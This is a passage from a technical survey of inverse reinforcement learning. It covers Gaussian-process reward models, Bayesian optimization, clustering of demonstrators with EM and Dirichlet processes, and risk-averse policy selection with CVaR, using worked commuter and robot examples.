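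GPIRL maximizes the total with L-BFGS, a standard gradient method. Because the total can have several peaks, GPIRL restarts the search from random settings to reduce the risk of ending at a poor one. The restarts matter most with a second kernel, designed for rewards that change abruptly. This kernel first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve whose centre and steepness the algorithm also learns. With a centre of 3 and a scale of 0.3, distances of 2 and 4 become 0.03 and 0.97, while 10 and 12 both become 1. The reward can then change sharply around a distance of 3 and stay flat further away. But if the curve becomes steep before its centre is right, the gradient with respect to the centre vanishes and the search gets stuck.

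Inverting K_uu takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, and the algorithm does it at every step. In a world of 1,024 states, using every state as an inducing point would make the inversion take about a thousand times as much computation as using 100. Two well-placed points are in principle enough for a reward with two constant regions, but nobody knows the regions beforehand, so Levine and colleagues use the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. The forward planning in step 3 still covers the whole state space, however few inducing points are used.

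### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects placed at random. The reward is positive within 3 cells of one colour if a second colour is also within 2 cells, negative if only the first colour is near, and zero elsewhere. The features give the distance to the nearest object of each colour, either as a number or as a set of yes-or-no indicators.

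No weighted sum of the two relevant indicators can represent this reward. The second colour makes no difference when the first is far away, so its weight would have to be zero. But then the second colour couldn't change the reward from negative to positive when the first is near.

The demonstrations were paths of 8 steps, in a world where 30% of moves went in a random direction. Levine and colleagues measured the regret of the optimal policy for each learned reward in the original world and in four new ones with different object positions. They repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more paths (at least 128 actions, in a world of 1,024 states), GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. This held with up to 12 colours, most of them irrelevant.

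Two baselines were maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward and the same method with a Laplace prior. A third was FIRL, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that builds nonlinear features but assumes an optimal demonstrator. All three improved with more paths but remained worse than GPIRL, and five other methods did worse than these three.

The simulated demonstrators followed exactly the model of behaviour that GPIRL and the maximum entropy methods assume, so GPIRL's advantage over those methods probably comes from its nonlinear reward. GPIRL outperformed FIRL partly because FIRL assumes optimal behaviour.

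In the second test, a car on a three-lane highway could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. It was supposed to go as fast as possible but stay below twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With binary features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the baselines on the original highway but much better on new ones. The baselines had learned rewards that worked on the highway where the demonstrations took place but relied on the wrong features.

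GPIRL also did better than the baselines when given 2 to 16 demonstrations by a person, and about as well as it did with simulated ones. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that their model of imperfect choice is reasonable for people. This is modest evidence, since the person was following a prescribed driving policy in a simple simulator.

Both tests suit GPIRL because the rewards are nonlinear and the features include everything the reward depends on. Levine and colleagues expect linear maximum entropy methods to do about as well if good linear features are available. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), which extends the approach to continuous control, found that its linear version needed fewer demonstrations in such cases. Like a linear model, GPIRL can't make up for missing features.

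### The uncertainty that GPIRL discards

GPIRL estimates a single value for each inducing reward and kernel parameter. The Gaussian process still gives a variance for the reward at other states, but for a given kernel this variance depends only on how far those states are from the inducing points in feature space. The variance can indicate that the main street is unfamiliar, but it doesn't measure how strongly the demonstrations support the inducing rewards.

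Suppose the commuter's road is the only inducing point, and she has waited for the bus three mornings in a row. With σ = 2 and the Boltzmann likelihood, the exact posterior for the road reward has a standard deviation of about 1.5. GPIRL uses a point estimate for this reward, so its standard deviation is 0 however many mornings the observer has seen. For the side street, GPIRL would give a standard deviation of 1.6, while the exact value is 1.8. The error is potentially largest at the randomly chosen inducing points, because their rewards also have a standard deviation of 0, even if the demonstrator never went near them.

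For new environments, Levine and colleagues use only the mean of the Gaussian process. This mean returns to zero far from all inducing points, and zero isn't always neutral. If the road's reward is −2, the unfamiliar main street looks better than the road only because the observer knows nothing about it. Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance to plan conservatively or to ask for more demonstrations in unfamiliar states. Either would still ignore the uncertainty about the inducing rewards.

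Dilkas (2019), in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, tried to restore it by fitting a normal distribution q(u) to the inducing rewards. The method maximizes

E[log P(D|r)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

where the average runs over rewards drawn from the approximation, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(u) has moved from the prior p(u). Other states keep their full variance given u, so the method doesn't need GPIRL's approximation in step 2. The average has no closed form, but Dilkas proved that one can differentiate inside the integral, which makes it possible to estimate the gradient from sampled rewards.

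The tests used tiny environments, one of which had three states and two demonstrated actions. The fitted covariances differed between clear and noisy demonstrations but did not reflect the amount of data. This is a serious shortcoming because credible intervals should generally narrow as demonstrations accumulate.

### Learning the features as well

A standard kernel works badly if states with similar features have opposite rewards. In the binary world benchmark, for example, every cell is red or blue, and a state's features are the colours of the nine cells in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The reward is +1 for exactly four blue cells, −1 for five, and 0 otherwise.

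Changing one cell can therefore change the reward from +1 to −1, while two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each have the same reward but can differ in eight cells. If blue is 1, red is 0 and every relevance weight is 1, the prior correlation is 0.61 for the pair with opposite rewards and 0.02 for the pair with equal rewards. Changing the relevance weights doesn't solve this, because all nine cells matter equally.

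*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds a second Gaussian process, which turns the original features into new ones that the reward's Gaussian process takes as input. In binary world, a useful new feature would be the number of blue cells. The algorithm learns both layers together from the demonstrated actions.

With 128 demonstrations in binary world, the new features separated the states into clusters with equal rewards. GPIRL and its deep version both performed satisfactorily in the original world, but the deep version had significantly lower regret in new worlds. It also had the lowest regret on objectworld and the highway. Inducing points reduce the complexity of the matrix calculations from n³ to nm², where n is the number of states and m is the number of inducing points.

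Jin and colleagues keep a distribution only over quantities in the feature layer. They use a single value for each inducing reward and point estimates in both layers when predicting rewards, although they describe the method as handling uncertainty in a principled way. Their experiments measure policy quality but not the accuracy of any credible interval, so the results support the learned features but not the uncertainty estimates.

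Other extensions changed the data or the function that the Gaussian process describes. Lee, Choi and Oh added demonstrations of what not to do, because ordinary demonstrations provide little information about states with low rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) used a Gaussian process to model a function from which it derives both values and rewards, but it too keeps only the mean. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to Q-values. Objectworld is still used to check inferred rewards against the true ones, as in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026).

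### A Gaussian process over the fit

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use a Gaussian process for a different purpose in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, Bayesian optimization inverse reinforcement learning (BO-IRL), starts with a reward function that has a few unknown parameters. It evaluates a setting of these parameters by planning with the resulting reward and computing the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is lower when the fit is better. Each evaluation takes a lot of computation, so they use a Gaussian process to predict the fit of settings they have not yet tried.

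The algorithm next tries the setting with the greatest expected improvement on the best fit so far. Suppose the lowest negative log-likelihood so far is 10. One setting has a predicted value of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 11 with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvements are 0.5 and about 0.76, so the algorithm tries the second, which will probably fit worse than the current best but might fit much better.

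This uncertainty comes from a lack of computation rather than demonstrations. If the algorithm evaluated every setting, the variance would fall to zero even with a single demonstration, although many rewards could still fit equally well. To obtain a reward posterior, one would have to convert the fit back into a likelihood and multiply it by a prior.

Ordinary kernels predict the fit poorly because distant settings can produce identical behaviour, for instance when they differ only by potential shaping. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare reward functions by how strongly each prefers the demonstrated trajectory τ to random trajectories τ′ of the same length from the same starting state:

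ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))]

R(τ) is the trajectory's return. If the demonstration has a return of 5 and two random trajectories have 4 and 2, ρ is 0.71. Adding 3 to all three returns leaves ρ unchanged. Potential shaping also has almost no effect on ρ if the trajectories are long. With several demonstrations, each reward has a list of ρ values, and the kernel compares these lists.

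When transitions are random, the method fails to identify some pairs of rewards as equivalent. One reward function might give −1 for every wait, and another 9 or −11 depending on whether the bus comes. Both lead the commuter to the same choices, but they give individual trajectories different returns and therefore different values of ρ.

Balakrishnan and colleagues counted how many iterations each algorithm needed to match the demonstrator's return. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average number of iterations, on a small gridworld and a model of the road network of Börlange in Sweden:

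| Algorithm | Gridworld | Börlange |
|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with ρ | 70%, 16 iterations | 100%, 2 iterations |
| BO-IRL with an ordinary kernel | 50%, 30 iterations | 80%, 9.5 iterations |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 80%, 631 iterations | 80%, 98 iterations |

BO-IRL needed far fewer rounds of planning than the Bayesian sampler, although the sampler succeeded slightly more often on the gridworld. The comparison favours an optimizer because a sampler needs many iterations to represent a whole posterior. Even so, the sampler assigned high probability to rewards near the true one but missed other regions that fit equally well, as a chain that has not mixed would. In Börlange, these regions included any reward with the right trade-off between travel time and left turns.

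A reward that fit the demonstrations better sometimes produced a worse policy. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and one of the unknown parameters was how close it had to get. By iteration 90, BO-IRL had found a reward that explained the demonstrations better than the one from iteration 11. But under the new reward, a large area around the target counted as success, and the arm reached the target less often.

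## Several demonstrators or several goals

The methods in the previous sections assume that one reward function explains all the demonstrations. Many datasets break this assumption because they combine the behaviour of several people, or of one person who wants different things at different times. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the shops safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next.

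### An average that fits nobody

Suppose an observer has records of 100 mornings from the commuter who dislikes the walk (road reward −2) and 100 from the one who enjoys it (+1), but thinks they all come from one person. With β = 1, the first commuter waits on about 74 mornings and the second on about 29, so the records show 103 waits in 200 mornings. The best-fitting road reward is about −0.9, which describes someone almost indifferent between waiting and walking. An app relying on this estimate would tell both commuters to wait, which is right for the first but would give the second a regret of about 1.6.

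The posterior shows no sign of the problem. With a uniform prior from −5 to 5, the 90% credible interval runs from about −1.1 to −0.4 and contains neither true reward. Data from more mornings would only narrow the interval.

To tell the two types of commuter apart, the observer needs several mornings known to come from the same person. If every morning came from a different anonymous commuter, an even mix of the two types would produce the same data as a town of nearly indifferent people.

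If the records are grouped by person, the observer could analyse each person separately. This avoids the false average, but a few mornings provide little evidence about anyone's tastes. The methods below pool evidence across similar demonstrators.

### A fixed number of types

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that there are at most K types of demonstrator, each with its own reward function, and that each trajectory comes from one type. They estimate the types by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

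1. For every trajectory i and type j, compute the probability zᵢⱼ that the trajectory belongs to the type. This is proportional to ρⱼ Π P(a|s,Rⱼ), where ρⱼ is the type's estimated share of the trajectories and the product runs over the trajectory's actions.
2. Set each share ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the trajectories. Then choose each reward Rⱼ to maximize the likelihood of all the trajectories, with trajectory i counting in proportion to zᵢⱼ.

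For example, suppose the algorithm starts with two types, with rewards of −2 and +1 and equal shares. One commuter waits on four mornings out of five and another on two out of five. Their probabilities of belonging to the type at −2 are 94% and 24%, respectively. In the second step, the first commuter counts almost fully towards that type and the other counts for about a quarter. The new rewards are about −1.9 and −0.2, and the shares are 59% and 41%. The algorithm then recomputes the probabilities with these values.

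In a 5 × 5 gridworld with puddles, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used five paths from a demonstrator who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set the number of types, K, to 5. The algorithm produced two distinct policies and three copies, so the excess types did no harm. Some paths fitted both demonstrators, and the algorithm divided these paths between types.

In another experiment, one person drove a simulated car in four styles, which combined avoiding or causing collisions with staying on the road or being willing to leave it. The learner then received a new recording in one of these styles. A learner that first clustered the old recordings performed better than one that used only the new recording and one that pooled all the recordings. This is direct evidence that pooling is harmful, though the same person acted out all four styles.

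EM produces probabilities for the types but only a point estimate of each type's reward. It can also stop at a local optimum that depends on the random starting values. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, address this by clustering the demonstrations by their features and starting EM from the result. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* mentions that Yang and colleagues used EM to divide students into types by their behaviour. Like most methods of this kind, theirs required discrete states, which they described with 17 features.

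### A shared prior for different people

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead give every demonstrator her own reward function and assume that all these rewards come from a common population. The observer doesn't know the population's distribution beforehand and infers it together with the individual rewards. If φ stands for the parameters of that distribution, and Dₘ for the demonstrations of person m, the posterior is

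p(φ, R₁, …, R_M | D) ∝ p(φ) Π p(Rₘ|φ) p(Dₘ|Rₘ)

In a hierarchical model, each person's actions are evidence about her own reward. Her reward is evidence about the distribution of rewards in the population, which is evidence about everyone else's reward.

Suppose data from earlier commuters show that road rewards are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. A new commuter's first few mornings, taken alone, suggest a reward of +1 with a standard error of 2. Combining the two gives an estimate of −1.4, because the population data are more informative than her short record. If her data still suggest +1 after enough mornings to reduce the standard error to 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.9.

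In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's version, the rewards of all states are non-negative and add up to one. This fixes their scale, so the observer can also infer a separate β for each demonstrator. Their simplest algorithm draws rewards for every demonstrator from the prior and weights each draw by how probable it makes all the demonstrations. This becomes inefficient as the number of demonstrators grows. If one draw in ten suits any given demonstrator, only one in ten billion suits all ten of a group. They therefore also used a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, the accept-or-reject random walk that PolicyWalk uses.

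In tests on random decision processes, with one 50-step demonstration for each of up to about 20 reward functions, the hierarchical model lost less return than a model with a single shared reward, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. The single-reward model slowly got worse as the data included more demonstrators with different rewards. However, the comparison favours the hierarchical model because the simulated rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumes.

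A population made up of distinct types needs a prior that allows clusters. If half the commuters are near −2 and half near +1, a normal distribution fitted to them peaks at about −0.5, where there are no commuters. The model would then pull its estimates for people with short records towards that value, though less strongly than pooling does.

### The Chinese restaurant rule

The Dirichlet process is such a prior, and it doesn't require the observer to specify the number of clusters. It is a probability distribution over distributions. Its two parameters are a base distribution, from which each cluster's reward is drawn, and a concentration α, which controls how readily new clusters appear. A mixture of K types whose shares have a symmetric Dirichlet(α/K) prior becomes a Dirichlet process mixture as K goes to infinity.

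Its consequences are easier to see in the Chinese restaurant rule. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time and tend to sit at popular tables. The customers are trajectories, the tables are clusters, and everyone at a table has the same reward function. If n trajectories already have a cluster, the next one joins cluster k, which has nₖ members, or starts a new cluster with probabilities

P(cluster k) = nₖ / (n + α)

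P(new cluster) = α / (n + α)

With α = 1 and clusters of 6 and 3, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of a given grouping, so a sampler can remove any trajectory and treat it as the last to arrive.

The observer then multiplies these prior probabilities by the likelihood of the trajectory's actions. Suppose the cluster of six has a road reward of −2, the cluster of three has a road reward of +1, and a new commuter walks three mornings in a row. For a new cluster, the observer averages the likelihood over the base distribution, which here is uniform from −5 to 5.

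| Cluster | Prior | Probability of three walks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road reward −2 | 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| Road reward +1 | 0.3 | 0.359 | 0.726 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.205 |

If she walks ten mornings in a row, the probability of a new cluster rises to 52%. A commuter at +1 would still wait on 29% of mornings, so ten walks suggest that she values walking at more than +1.

The number of clusters depends partly on the prior. With α = 1, the expected number under the prior is about 2.9 for 10 trajectories and 5.2 for 100. With α = 5, it is about 8.5 for 20. Users may have no more reason to choose a particular α than a particular K, but the data can outweigh the choice of α, whereas EM can never produce more than K types.

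### Choi and Kim's sampler

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined the Dirichlet process with the Boltzmann likelihood. Their sampler alternates between the trajectories' clusters and the clusters' rewards:

1. For each trajectory, propose a cluster by the restaurant rule, leaving that trajectory out of the counts. If the proposal is a new cluster, draw a reward for it from the base distribution.
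2. Accept the proposal with probability min{1, P(trajectory | proposed reward) / P(trajectory | current reward)}.
3. For each cluster, propose a new reward by moving a short way up the gradient of the log posterior and adding noise. Accept or reject it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, using all the trajectories in the cluster.

Step 2 compares only likelihoods because the proposals already follow the prior. For the commuter who walked three times, the sampler always accepts a move from the cluster at −2 to one at +1, and it accepts the reverse move about 5% of the time.

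The samplers below use Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown directly from its distribution given all the others. A cluster assignment is drawn in proportion to the weighted probabilities in the table. An exact draw requires the average likelihood for a new cluster, which has no simple formula when the reward has many parts. Choi and Kim's sampler avoids computing this average by testing a single random reward. But with many feature weights, a random reward seldom fits better than an existing one, so the chain may take a long time to add a needed cluster.

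The cluster numbers in the samples are arbitrary. If clusters 1 and 2 swap members and rewards halfway through a run, the average reward of cluster 1 over the run is again one that no demonstrator has. The probability that two demonstrators share a cluster doesn't depend on the numbering.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two preferred high speed and avoided collisions but kept to opposite lanes, and the third drove more slowly and liked to hit other cars. Each driver provided three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten datasets:

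| Method | Clusters found | Return lost, original drivers | Return lost, new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM with up to 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM with up to 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal base | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when Choi and Kim gave it the correct number of types, because it often merged different drivers and got stuck with that grouping. It did much worse than analysing each trajectory separately. The Dirichlet process improved on separate analysis by about a third, a smaller gain than the comparison with EM suggests.

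In an 8 × 8 gridworld with three reward functions, all methods did about equally well when each demonstrator provided few trajectories. With more data, both clustering methods did better than separate inference, and the Dirichlet process did better than EM. It also converged faster, because EM solves several complete inverse reinforcement learning problems in every iteration.

The last experiment used the game *Mario Bros.*, with three runs from each of four players: an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector, an enemy killer, and a player who hurried past both. The sampler found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's and split the enemy killer's runs into two clusters. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's run as an error. The two enemy-killer clusters had the same weight for kills but weights of −1.00 and −0.42 for coins,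 so the split may reflect how strongly the player avoided coins in each run. EM grouped the players less accurately even after 100 restarts.

The posterior also provides a prior for the next demonstrator. After M earlier trajectories, her reward equals that of existing cluster k with probability nₖ/(M + α) and is new with probability α/(M + α). Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method also uses old clusters to interpret new behaviour, but it must treat a new kind of demonstrator as a mixture of the old kinds.

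### Several goals in one demonstration

Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays the same throughout a trajectory. But suppose the commuter walks to a café and back, turning right at a corner on the way out and left at the same corner on the way back. If the reward depends only on the state, a single reward has to treat one turn as a mistake or both as equally good.

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the restaurant rule to single actions instead of whole trajectories. Each group of actions has a reward that is positive at one state, the subgoal, and zero everywhere else. In the example, the subgoals could be the café and her home. Complicated behaviour then requires several simple rewards instead of one complicated one.

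A Gibbs sampler alternates between choosing a subgoal for each group and choosing a group for each action. An action's probability of joining a group is proportional to the group's size times the Boltzmann probability of that action for someone heading to its subgoal. If a step leads equally well towards two subgoals, the likelihoods cancel. With groups of 6 and 3 actions, the odds are then simply 2 to 1. (For choosing a subgoal, the published formula adds the probabilities of the group's actions. It should multiply them, as the paper's own joint model does.)

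The sampler ignores the order of the actions, so a group may not be a continuous segment of the demonstration. An ambiguous step on the way to the café can be assigned to the group for home. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses context to infer which reward applies at each step. Its neural network can use information from earlier steps of the trajectory, but the number of rewards is fixed.

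Michini and How restrict subgoals to states that the demonstrator visited, so the algorithm can do all its forward planning in advance, once for each visited state. In a gridworld of 400 states, this planning took 15.3 seconds, and each iteration then took 0.21 seconds. Ramachandran and Amir's method took 3.27 seconds per iteration because it had to plan again each time. With this restriction, the algorithm can't infer a goal that the demonstrator was heading for but didn't reach.

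Michini and How compared a subgoal method with three single-reward methods. When the demonstrator's reward was a single weighted sum of features, the subgoal method matched the demonstrated actions as well as the other three did. In another test, the demonstrator visited three places and returned to the start. The single-reward methods failed to converge, while the subgoal method found all four destinations. Michini and How measured success on the same actions they used for fitting, which favours a model that can give each action its own goal, so finding the correct destinations is stronger evidence for the subgoal method than matching the actions.

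Apparent subgoals can also come from habits. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a taxi driver who gets to a landmark by driving to his workplace next to it first, because he knows that route well. Michini and How's model could infer that he wanted to visit his workplace. Cundy and Filan instead assume one reward and a set of habitual routes, and apply the Boltzmann model to the choice between routes and single moves. Their method predicted the goals of players of Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles, much better than ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. However, the number of ways to divide a trajectory into habits can grow exponentially.

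### A parallel sampler from 2026

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* reimplements Choi and Kim's model and spreads the work over several processors. It uses a 10 × 10 version of objectworld, the grid of coloured objects on which Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL. One type of demonstrator is meant to seek red objects and avoid blue ones, and the other to do the opposite. Each type provides ten trajectories of 20 steps.

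The experiment measures clustering by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the inferred groups match the true ones and about 0 if they match no better than chance. After 500 sweeps through the data on a single processor, the sampler scored 1.000. The maximum entropy baseline scored 0, but this was guaranteed because it fits one reward to everyone and so puts all trajectories in one group. EM would have been a more informative baseline.

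The grouping was perfect, but the inferred rewards were inaccurate. With the weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between true and inferred weights was 1.355, worse than the baseline's 1.194. Perpendicular vectors of that length are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights had little in common with the true ones. Part of the reason may be that the grid contained no blue objects, so no behaviour could reveal how much anyone liked blue.

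The result was also sensitive to the settings. In the main run, the sampler settled on two clusters after about 250 sweeps, but another run with the same α of 5 still had three clusters after 300 sweeps and scored 0.458. At 300 sweeps, values of α from 1 to 5 all gave that score, while 7 gave 0.667 and 10 gave 0.547, both with four clusters. The perfect score shows that the sampler can find the right grouping, but 20 trajectories with no reported comparison of several chains are not enough to show that it does so reliably.

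Adding a third type of demonstrator, who liked black objects, lowered the score to 0.58. Because the original grid had no blue objects, the second type only avoided red, and its trajectories often resembled those of the third. Only one of 20 further random grids contained red, blue and black objects, and the score on that grid was 0.48. The paper claims that the sampler identified three clusters in all runs, but it also reports that on this grid the chain found three only temporarily and kept merging two of them. Demonstrators with different rewards may be impossible to separate if their environment leads them to behave the same way.

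The parallel version divides the trajectories among several worker processes and merges their clusters after every sweep. These are the results for two types after 100 sweeps:

| Workers | Time in seconds | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.035 |

The collapse happens because the merge treats two clusters as the same only if their weights differ by less than 0.000001. Each worker changes its copy of the weights independently, typically in steps of 0.01, so one accepted step is enough to split a shared cluster in two. With 16 workers and 20 trajectories, the sampler ended up with 16 to 18 clusters, almost one per trajectory. The paper proposes having a single process update all the weights and send them to the workers, but it doesn't test this. Without a working fix, the speedup of 4.79 times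 with eight workers is of little use, because the groups are nearly random.

### Grouping by behaviour first

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) write in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian methods for inferring the number of types still require a lot of computation in continuous environments. Their non-Bayesian alternative, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, divides them into clusters, and then learns a reward for each cluster.

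They compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural method that learns the groups and policies together and needs the number of types set in advance. On a simulated hopping robot with three types of behaviour, Ess-InfoGAIL had an adjusted Rand index of 1.00 when told to find three types, 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve. CoMI-IRL scored 1.00 without being given the number. Setting the wrong number of types can therefore do much more harm than the puddle experiment suggested.

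Grouping demonstrations by behaviour can split a single goal into several clusters. When a robot arm had to reach one of six targets, CoMI-IRL produced twelve clusters, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip, but the reward learned for a single cluster also penalized the other elbow position. Its distance from the true reward was 0.71, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six types. Taking the higher of the two clusters' rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which clusters share a goal.

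## Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

An apprentice can follow only one policy, even when the posterior contains thousands of rewards with different optimal policies. The travel app has this problem after the service cut, when walking has only a 54% posterior probability of being the better choice.

### Planning for the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that an apprentice who wants the highest expected return can plan just once, with the posterior mean of the reward. The proof uses the same linearity as PolicyWalk's shortcut. For a fixed policy π,

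V^π(s,R) = w(s,π)·R

Here w(s,π) is the row of (I − γT^π)⁻¹ that belongs to state s. It lists how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and it doesn't depend on the reward. Averaging both sides over the posterior therefore gives

E[V^π(s,R)] = w(s,π)·E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return from every state. It also has the lowest expected regret, because the average optimal value V*(s,R) does not depend on the apprentice's policy.

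The commuter's road reward has a posterior mean of about −3.2. Walking is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (−3.2 + 0.9 × 10) = 4.2 on average, and waiting is worth 3.8, so the app should tell her to walk. The median, which minimizes the expected absolute error instead of the squared error, is a poor basis for planning because it doesn't reflect how bad the unlikely rewards are.

The 2007 theorem is stated for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses in all states into one number, but its proof only works for p = 1, the plain sum. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are equally probable. In state A, going left loses 1 under R₁ and going right loses 1.1 under R₂. In state B, going left loses 1.1 under R₁ and going right loses 1 under R₂. The optimal policy for the mean reward goes left in A and right in B, so it loses 1 in one of the states under either reward. If only the largest loss in any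 state matters (p = ∞), always going left is better, because it loses 1.1 under R₁ and nothing under R₂, for an expected loss of 0.55 instead of 1.

The theorem also casts doubt on Choi and Kim's comparison, in which the posterior mean lost far more return than the MAP estimate. The Gaussian prior matched the true weights, so with that prior an exactly computed mean should have done at least as well on average as the MAP estimate if the demonstrator had followed the assumed model.

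Planning for the mean requires known transition probabilities. If they are uncertain too, w varies together with R, and the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. The theorem also assumes that the apprentice will learn nothing more. Telling the commuter to walk has an expected regret of about 0.29, because she may hate walking enough to prefer the wait. An app that could ask her first would avoid that loss, so the question is worthwhile if asking it lowers her reward by less than 0.29. The apprentice must also be indifferent to risk, accepting a large loss under one plausible reward in exchange for enough small gains under the others.

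### A small chance of disaster

Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road or a shortcut. Ten equally probable rewards from its posterior give these returns:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Shortcut | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −30 |

The shortcut has a mean reward of 5.1 and the main road 5.0, so a risk-neutral robot takes the shortcut. But there is a 10% chance that the robot's owner would consider this a disaster, perhaps because the shortcut runs through the flower beds.

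Value at risk at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches with probability at least α. With α = 0.9, it is 4 for the main road and 9 for the shortcut. The shortcut looks safe by this measure because its disastrous outcome falls in the worst 10%, which value at risk ignores. CVaR is the average of the worst 1 − α of outcomes. Here that is the single worst sample, so CVaR is 3 for the main road and −30 for the shortcut.

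Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose CVaR because it takes account of the tail. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, whereas CVaR leads to a convex problem. With a finite sample, however, one can't simply average all outcomes at or below the value at risk. For the shortcut this would include all ten samples and give 5.1. A definition that works for samples too is

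CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

For the shortcut, σ = 9 gives 9 − 3.9/0.1 = −30.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some papers measure costs or losses, so the bad outcomes are in the right tail. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* follows this convention and uses value at risk to check an already chosen policy. The algorithm computes the policy's regret under each sampled reward and sorts the results. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest regret estimates the 95% value at risk, and the 961st is an upper bound on it with 95% confidence. The bound assumes independent samples, so a strongly autocorrelated chain needs a wider margin. ActiveVaR uses the same quantity to choose which demonstration to request.

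### Unknown rewards and bad luck

The robot's risk would be different if it knew the reward and each trip through the shortcut had a 10% chance of an accident. A single trip has the same odds in both cases: 90% for a return of 9 and 10% for −30. But over 100 trips, independent accidents largely average out, and the total usually lies between about 280 and 740. If the uncertainty is about the owner's wishes, the total is either 900 or −3,000, because every trip has the same return.

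Brown and colleagues call uncertainty about the reward epistemic risk and randomness in the transitions aleatoric risk. Their CVaR covers only epistemic risk, since each return in the calculation is already an average over the random transitions. Further demonstrations can reduce epistemic risk but not aleatoric risk.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates uncertainty from known danger in a route-planning experiment, though the unknown there is a crash probability rather than a reward. One agent used CVaR with a single estimate of that probability and was unsafe while the data contained few observations of the hazard. Another used a set of plausible probabilities and avoided the hazard throughout, at first because it was unfamiliar and later because the data showed it was dangerous. A risk-averse objective is therefore not enough if the estimate it uses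 leaves out the uncertainty.

### Balancing return against risk

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximizes a weighted sum of the expected return and CVaR:

λ E[ψ(π,R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π,R)]

In the basic version, ψ(π,R) is the return of policy π under reward R. With λ = 1 the method optimizes for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it optimizes only for the tail. If the robot has to choose one route permanently, the main road is better at α = 0.9 for any λ below 0.997, because the shortcut's mean return is only slightly higher.

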